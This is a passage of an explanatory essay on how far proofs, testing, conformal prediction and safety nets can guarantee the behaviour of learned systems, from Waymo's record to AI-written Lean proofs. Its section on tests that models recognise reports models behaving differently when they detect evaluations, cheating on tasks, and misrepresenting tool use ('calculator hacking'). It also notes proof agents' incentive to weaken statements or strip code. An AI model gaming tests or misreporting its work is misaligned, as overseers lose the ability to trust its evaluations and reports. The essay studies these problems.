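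The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. Only experience can show whether that process behaves as the theorem describes, so in Fetzer's view no proof could guarantee what a real machine will do. Ten computer scientists signed a letter condemning his article as irresponsible and dangerous. Other critics said that verification had never promised certainty about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise saw program verification as applied mathematics, whose results depend on how well a mathematical model fits the physical system.

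Murray's false certificates support Fetzer's distinction, because a correct theorem and a formally verified program still led to wrong predictions about a real computer. They also support a reply to him. When Murray added the computer's rounding to the theorem, the known false certificates disappeared. A proof cannot show that its assumptions fit the machine, but it can make those assumptions explicit enough for engineers to test. (Researchers now have a similar dispute about proofs for general-purpose AI.)

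### What is different about learned components

Most of these gaps also affect conventional engineering. In 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software used a slightly inaccurate value for a tenth of a second, and after about 100 hours of operation the timing error had grown to a third of a second. The tools for conventional software can also be faulty. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 bugs in compilers, which turn source code into computer instructions.

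Bridge designers also depend on a model of the surroundings. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had treated the wind as a steady push, but the wind made the deck twist back and forth until it broke. Their calculation omitted this twisting, much as a generator trained only on dry runways would omit wet ones.

After Tacoma Narrows, engineers studied how wind makes a deck oscillate and began testing models of new bridges in wind tunnels. They could describe the danger with a few quantities, such as wind speed and the deck's shape and stiffness. Nobody has a comparably short list of what can change a camera picture enough to make a network's output wrong. Researchers therefore have to train the model of the surroundings on examples, as they do the network, and that model's errors are hard to bound outside those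 examples.

Conventional software can also receive bad sensor readings, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed. But an altitude sensor has a stated error, perhaps 10 metres, and an engineer can prove that a control program works for every reading within that range. A camera's data sheet may state a limit on the noise in each pixel, but not on the error in the network's estimate of where the aircraft is. A proof of local robustness doesn't limit that error either, because an estimate that stays nearly the same under small changes to the image can still be wrong.

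Engineers can also allow for uncertainty by adding a margin. A thicker beam resists many kinds of extra load, including some the designers did not predict. In the taxiing system, a wider runway would allow larger steering errors, but engineers still need a limit on those errors to know how wide is enough. Neither the generator nor the table of error rates provides such a limit for unfamiliar pictures.

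## Guarantees from testing and track record

When no proof covers the conditions a machine will meet, people can still judge it by its past performance. In his 2023 Collège de France lecture, *Intelligence artificielle*, Bottou compared this to the way people trust taxi drivers. Passengers trust a driver without examining the driver's brain because the driver has passed a performance test for a driving licence and a knowledge test for a taxi licence, and has a clean police record.

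Bottou doubted that people could read a robot taxi's record in the same way. Everybody knows what excessive beer intake on a human driver's record implies, because they know a lot about humans, but nobody knows what it would imply for a robot. Knowing how a machine works helps people interpret its record, so looking inside the machine and studying its record are not really alternatives.

In an experiment from the same lecture, Bottou and three colleagues trained a network to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples, so shape alone could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. The network scored 84.3% on data of this kind, but only 10.1% when the colours matched the label 10% of the time. Someone who knew that the network relied on colour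 would have known not to trust the first score.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

For small p, this happens when n is more than about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a machine fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure. The required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p if one failure occurs and about 6.3/p if two occur.

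By this rule, a driving test is very weak evidence. An hour without a serious mistake shows only that the learner makes fewer than three serious mistakes an hour. Examiners can accept such a short test because they already know a lot about people, including that someone who notices pedestrians today will probably notice them tomorrow.

The rule requires three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years, for the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. The looser engine limit, one in 10 million hours, requires 30 million hours. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 twin-engine airliners would accumulate that many engine hours in five years, but it would be carrying passengers before anyone had evidence that the engines met the limit.

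Two papers drew this conclusion for ordinary software in 1993. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical programs need. Fixing bugs along the way does not solve the problem, because each repair produces a new program with no track record. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third of the bugs in some large programs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Testers will probably never see such a bug, and a program may have many.

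Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result by a different calculation. Suppose an engineer begins with no idea of the failure rate λ, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees the program run for a time T without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

T / (T + t)

With no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An engineer can justify more confidence with prior knowledge, such as that the same team's earlier programs rarely failed. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that no such knowledge was strong enough to show, after only a few years of testing, that a program met a failure target of one in a billion.

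These limits apply to engine software too, but aviation authorities accept evidence about how that software was developed instead. A trained model has less of this evidence, so more depends on the tests.

### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the distances a driverless fleet would need to drive to show each result with 95% confidence. The second row also assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the developers want an 80% chance of showing it.

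| What the developers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

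Driverless taxis have since made it practical to drive the smaller of these distances. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) analysed the first 56.7 million miles and compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, though such crashes are so rare that the true reduction could have been anywhere from 39% to 99%.

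Waymo's record is too short to establish its death rate. Even 127 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate used in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The distance needed also depends on what counts as a failure. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. If that crash counts against Waymo, the distance needed to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

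The comparison with people has weaknesses too. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many go unreported. Waymo also decides where its cars drive and when to suspend the service, and most of the miles were on city streets in places with mild weather. The results are good evidence about driving on those streets, but much weaker evidence about driving on a motorway in snow.

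Waymo also changed its software repeatedly during those miles, so the record combines the results of several versions. If the current version had driven 5 million miles without a death, that would show only that its rate was below 60 deaths per 100 million miles. Adding the earlier miles is reasonable if no update has made the driving more dangerous. Developers test for this before each release, but the "negative flips" in language models show that a version that is better on average can still fail where the old one succeeded.

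A low crash rate can also hide a fault. In autumn 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times that school year. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, and the company later issued a recall. The cars had not hit a child, so the fault hardly showed in the crash figures.

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but cars with the same software can fail together. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at the same time and blocked streets. Millions of ordinary miles provide little evidence about how the cars will behave on a day like that. But Waymo's record is already better evidence about injuries in ordinary city traffic than any existing proof about a driving network.

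### Conformal prediction

A test record can also show how large a margin to leave around a model's answers. Conformal prediction, one of three methods that Bottou listed in 2015 under stronger contracts, is based on this idea. The network that estimates the remaining life of bearings is a good example, because overestimating that life is the dangerous error.

Suppose engineers take 99 bearings that played no part in training, get a lifetime estimate for each and run them until they fail. They record how many hours too long each estimate was, using a negative number if it was too short, and sort the results from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 60 hours, they subtract 60 hours from every future estimate. The next bearing then has at least a 90% chance of lasting at least as long as its reduced estimate.

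The proof involves ranking the next bearing's error together with the other 99. If that bearing comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no more than 60 hours.

In general, with n calibration examples and an allowed failure rate α, the margin is the error in position k, where

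k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The method requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings, and the guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, though the margin will then be large. For an object recogniser, the same procedure produces a set of possible answers, such as "cat or fox", that contains the right one at least 90% of the time.

Makers of engine discs use a limit that about one disc in 1,000 would fail to meet. To match that rate with conformal prediction, engineers would need at least 999 bearings, and with exactly 999 the margin would be the largest error they had seen. For a rate of one in a billion they would need almost a billion bearings, so the method is still limited by how much they can test.

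The 90% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the 99 bearings. One particular set of 99 will usually give a true coverage (the share of new bearings that last as long as promised) somewhere between 83% and 95%. It is also an average over different kinds of bearing. Suppose 80% of bearings work inland and 20% near the sea, where salt makes their wear harder to predict. The coverage could be 97.5% inland and only 60% by the sea:

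0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

An airline that flies mostly between islands would get much less than the promised 90% coverage. Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately with 99 seaside bearings, but only if they know that the sea matters and have enough bearings from there. They cannot keep dividing the bearings into smaller groups until every bearing has its own guarantee. Vladimir Vovk, who developed conformal prediction with colleagues, and other statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions about the data, a method that promised 90% coverage for each exact set of continuous readings would generally have to give ranges too wide to be useful.

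Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new bearing is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the airline industry moved until 60% of bearings worked near the sea, coverage would fall to 75% even if the network stayed the same. Aviation regulators ask for theoretical limits on a model's future errors, and these limits usually depend on the same assumption that the data distribution stays the same.

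Statisticians have found partial remedies. If engineers know how much the share of each kind of bearing has changed, they can weight the calibration examples to match. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) proposed another method, which widens the margin after each error and narrows it slightly after each success. Over a long period, this gives the right average coverage even if the data keep changing. But someone must learn the right answer soon after each prediction, and a run of errors can occur before the margin is wide enough. A run that might be tolerable when monitoring bearings would be unacceptable in a landing system.

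### Letting a model decline to answer

Selective classification, another method on Bottou's list, lets a model leave hard cases to someone else. Developers choose a confidence level below which the model gives no answer, then use labelled examples to bound its error rate on the rest. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied this to photographs from 1,000 categories in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, that when the network answered, its top five guesses would miss the right category at most 2% of the time. To meet that limit, the network answered for only about 60% of the photographs.

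This guarantee too applies to an average over data like the test data. On unfamiliar pictures, a network can be wrong with high confidence, as when a model classified a panda as a gibbon, so a confidence threshold would not necessarily reject the wrong answer.

The remaining method, KWIK (short for "knows what it knows"), avoids the assumption about data. Whatever order the inputs come in, a KWIK learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. Suppose a program has to predict the total price of baskets of fruit, with a fixed price per apple and per pear. It can answer "I don't know" for the first basket and for the first one with a different ratio of apples to pears, and it is given the true total each time. From these two totals it can calculate both prices, and it will then be right about every basket, including one with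 a thousand pears.

That guarantee holds under any distribution shift, but only because the programmer knew the form of the rule, a fixed price for each fruit. Nobody knows the form of the rule that separates pictures of mice from pictures of rats. KWIK therefore works best for tasks that already nearly have a specification.

### A proposal to certify failure rates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that regulators should certify AI systems by statistical testing. It points out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American framework for AI risk states an acceptable failure rate. An authority would first publish a maximum failure probability δ and the range of conditions ε in which it applies. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system's failure rate is below δ. The system would need a new certificate after each important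 update or if the conditions of use changed.

Their example is a car's emergency brake, which uses a network to recognise pedestrians in camera pictures. Glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise can affect these pictures. For each test picture, a tool called RoMA makes many altered copies and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer on each copy. If these confidence values follow a bell curve, either as recorded or after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would pass a chosen confidence threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds an allowance for chance.

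Setting δ publicly would be useful with any testing method, because people could then debate the acceptable risk before a product is on the road. RoMA also works without access to a network's inner workings. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact results and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

The example sets δ at one in a billion per hour, however, and there the tests run into the same difficulty as Butler and Finelli. Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the allowance for chance. Even if the measured failure rate were zero, it would require at least

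n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

pictures, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With α at 1% and δ at one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very cautious. They present the brake as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

RoMA uses a bell curve to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear among the copies. But an event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a thousand copies seldom include one beyond three or four. Checking that the copies fit the curve therefore reveals little about whether the curve is accurate that far out. In a test with a language model, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate is very good, but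 its error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

gRoMA also starts only from pictures that the network classifies correctly. It measures how often glare or a scratch would make the network miss a pedestrian it had recognised. A pedestrian it misses in a clear picture does not enter the calculation, so a certificate could be accurate and still leave out the brake's most common failure.

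### Tests that a model recognises

All these methods assume that a machine behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 the company admitted that the cars' software could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn during training to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

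If a model passes 3,000 safety tests in a row, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate in tests, with 95% confidence. The same bound applies in use only if the tests are a fair sample of use, or if the differences don't affect the model's behaviour. If the model can distinguish tests from use, its failure rate in use could be higher or lower, and more tests of the same kind won't show which.

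Many tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each one came from a test. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, and wrongly labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It often recognised tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file with a standard name.

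Models also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked about it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines some models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness until recently, but came close to American levels within a few months.

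A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it, and criticises Anthropic for reporting mainly the first. In 43% of test transcripts, Anthropic's automated reviewers found signs that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The figure does not measure whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

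In some experiments, models behave better when they identify a task as a test. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a similar pattern in other models. Suppressing their awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and strengthening that awareness reduced it.

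In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in six models working as agents. When they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, all six handled it worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. True and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models often guessed the wrong purpose and acted on that guess.

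An engineer who knows that a test overstates a part's performance can add a safety factor. In machine learning tests, the error can go in either direction and changes with the model and the wording, so nobody knows what factor to add.

A more promising remedy is to make the tests resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and replaced the last answer with one from a new model. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. The researchers also used the method to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were more accurate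 than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real system, and engineers may be able to remove those differences.

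Even better simulations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If no failures appear, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

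## Checking a model's outputs instead of proving the model

Even when developers cannot prove that a model never fails or test it enough to show that failures are rare, they can stop many failures from doing harm by adding simpler components that catch the model's bad outputs.

Take a drug pump in which a network chooses the rate, and suppose that any rate above 5 milligrams an hour is harmful. The network proposes a rate, and a short program compares it with 5. If the proposal is higher, the pump ignores it and uses a rate from the hospital's standard chart. This arrangement is a safety net. With f for the network, C for the check and g for the fallback, the pump's output for a patient x is

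f(x) if C accepts f(x)
g(x) otherwise

The pump never exceeds 5 milligrams an hour as long as the check C rejects every higher rate and the fallback g never gives one. Neither condition depends on the network, so the guarantee holds under any distribution shift, and developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. But the guarantee does not protect a patient who needs 1 milligram an hour and gets 4.

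The pattern predates its use with neural networks. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it for conventional software in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose complex flight-control program has a backup based on the simpler rules of the older 747.

### A safety net for collision avoidance

The networks that imitate ACAS Xu's table of advice suit this approach, because the table settles the right answer for every state it lists. At the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. One, HCAS, advises turns, and the other, VCAS, advises climbs and descents. Their method has four steps:

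1. Train networks to imitate the table.
2. Run them on every state in the table and compare the answers.
3. Store each state that a network gets wrong in a list of exceptions, together with the right advice.
4. In flight, look for the current state in the list. If it is there, use the stored advice, and otherwise ask the network.

Here the check comes before the network's proposal, because the developers already know every mistake the network can make on these states. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be an error but is acceptable here because the networks only have to memorise a finite table.

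| System | States in the table | Networks correct | Size of networks | Size of exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Each combined system gives the table's advice in every listed state. Even a poor network would pass, but it would need a longer list of exceptions. The VCAS networks are wrong on about 2% of states, yet the exceptions take up 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes). Looking up the advice takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, and ACAS X needs new advice only once a second.

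Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of these safety nets with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need. This comparison favors the safety nets, because the larger table covers many more states and stores a score for each possible piece of advice, whereas the safety nets give only the best advice. A list of the best advice, at one byte per state, would take about 35 MiB for VCAS and 2 MiB for HCAS, and the HCAS list would be smaller than its safety net. Networks could save much more memory on the full ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion states per network instead of 53,792, if they made few enough mistakes. Christensen and colleagues warn against using their sizes to estimate those for a system on that scale.

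The guarantee also covers only the listed states. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, so neighbouring values are about 9 degrees apart. If the other aircraft is 13 degrees to the left, the system treats it as 9 degrees to the left. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring states instead. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues presented an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu that covered whole regions between the listed states. They used verifiers, including Reluplex, to find the regions where the network might disagree with the table, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds.

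### When the check is easier to trust than the model

A safety net improves on the model only if people have better reasons to trust the check and the fallback than the model. The pump's check compares two numbers. The collision-avoidance check looks up an answer that engineers had already worked out. A pedestrian detector has no comparable check, because verifying "no pedestrian ahead" requires detecting pedestrians, which is the network's job. A second network could check the first, but trained models often make the same mistakes.

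Sometimes a trustworthy check removes the reason for using the model. Suppose an airline replaces every bearing after 2,000 hours and buys a network that estimates how long each one will last. A program could schedule each replacement at 2,000 hours or at the network's estimate, whichever comes first. No bearing would stay in service longer than it does today, however bad the network is. But the airline would still replace bearings that could last 3,000 hours, and to keep those in service longer it would have to trust the estimate.

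Designers also have to show that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 5)). If the check correctly detects an obstacle but triggers braking only 30 metres away, the car still crashes. Stopping can also cause problems, as it did when Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut.

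### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Formal proofs extend this kind of checking to any claim that people can state in a logical language. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does little harm here if a language model invents things, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

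The most famous example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day.

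They didn't have to read the 17 million lines. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

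Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, which two days after the release was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. People could therefore be sure of the theorem well before they understood the argument, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had not expected in 1979.

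The certificate covers only this proof, not how often Claude is right. Claude could fail on the next hundred problems, and the checker would reject its attempts. In mathematics, a rejection only wastes time. A collision-avoidance system needs an answer within a second, so it must also have a safe fallback for when there is no valid proof.

### Software that comes with a proof

AI can also write proofs about programs. The proof for seL4, the operating-system core from 2009, took about twenty person-years. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) notes that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the system. The amount of work such proofs take has kept verified software rare.

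In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. Their method starts from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. A small program called a harness passes each input to the library.

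Lim, Tu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore describe the method in *Pre-QED* (2026). Software turns each harness into a theorem that no input smaller than 64 MB can make the program crash, misuse memory or run forever. Claude then writes a proof, and a checker called Rocq accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. Claude could make the theorem trivial to prove by removing too much of the library, so the researchers penalise and audit changes to the code.

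The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do have to trust the harness and the theorem, the formal descriptions of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker with the computer it runs on.

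In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share memory. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Iris and its human-written proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. That affects how we should judge the model's ability, but not whether the new proofs are valid.

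These results offer a way around premise 3. A sorting routine can have a full contract even though the model that wrote it has only a weak one. Once a checker has accepted the proof, a programmer can rely on the routine without considering that a trained model wrote it. This works where the finished product is an ordinary program with a specification, but it does not help with Bottou's mouse recogniser, which has to remain a trained model.

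### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Proofs have become much easier to produce, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. Lim and colleagues describe a small library that lets a program read a block of data in pieces. Its harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The theorem that this sequence never crashes is true.

The library still has a bug. When a program requests bytes, the library caps the request at the total size of the data instead of the amount left. Suppose the data are 64 bytes long and a program requests 40 bytes twice. The second request should return the remaining 24 bytes, but the library copies 40, including 16 beyond the end. Reading in pieces is a proper use of the library, but the proof doesn't cover it because the harness never reads that way. So Bottou's inventive programmer could get into trouble even with a verified module.

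Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that call a library's functions in any permitted order with any permitted values. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly, as premise 2 requires. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. The proofs will be harder because they have to cover call sequences of any length.

AI can also draft specifications, but it often gets them wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem.

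In another case, researchers asked Claude to describe how the program Etcd implements a well-known method for keeping computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on the method, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

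Mathematicians have the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

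Trying to prove a statement exposes some of these mistakes. Nobody can prove the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, so its author would eventually notice. But trying to prove a statement that is true but too weak won't expose the mistake, and the proof may even be easier. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs therefore has a reason to weaken the statement. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because people settled on its statement long ago, without having a proof. Most software has no statement agreed on in advance.

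### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model

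A guarantee could state that, for every world model w in a chosen set,

P_w(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest acceptable risk. Using a set of models allows for uncertainty about which one is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide the acceptable risk, ideally by collective deliberation. They also want the world model to include every effect that matters for safety and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. For example, a model for a delivery robot need not predict where a pedestrian will walk. It can allow the pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, and a proof based on it would hold for anyone who moves no faster than that.

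Their case against relying on tests is similar to the one for aircraft software. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. As with boilers, theory was probably not the only cause of the drop.

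Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had made a stronger claim in 2023. In the title of their own paper, they called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's. They argued that even a far more intelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof would still limit what it could do when human supervision failed. People would have to trust only the proof checker, not the AI that wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that AI could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

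The claim is plausible if "controllable" means that no failure is possible, because tests cannot rule out every failure. Aircraft engines and their software do not meet that standard either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is less absolute and allows probability bounds as well as proofs.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice. The programme was called Safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple led it at first. ARIA planned for experts to write world models and specifications with help from AI. An AI system would then propose a solution to a practical problem, such as balancing an electricity grid, together with a proof that the solution was safe. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof, and a backup controller would take over if the real grid stopped matching the model.

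The plan also included research on training AI to produce such proofs. General-purpose models can now write very long proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis and the verified libraries show. This makes the third part of the proposal much more realistic than it was in 2024, but it doesn't provide the world models or the specifications.

### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson raised the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is really a proof about an approximation of it. For one of the dangers that worry people most, an AI that helps to design a virus, the approximation would have to include how the virus affects a human body, and nobody can model that in enough detail. Dickson also doubts that a proof alone could assure someone that a physical machine is safe, because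 they would have to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it matched the proof's description of it.

Engineers can accept much of this and still use proofs. The life limit on an engine disc also depends on a model and on inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee relative to a world model. The disagreement is therefore about which dangers people can model well enough. Engineers can test samples of a disc's metal until they crack, but nobody can run such tests on the spread of a new virus through a population.

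*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment with games that illustrates how a faulty world model affects a valid proof. The researchers gave AI agents a puzzle game without telling them the rules. A block has to reach an exit before it uses up a budget of moves and spells. On two levels, the researchers set the budgets at 18 and 35, each one unit below the minimum needed to win, so neither level was winnable. Their system learned the rules by playing, wrote them in Lean and tried to prove that no sequence of actions could win.

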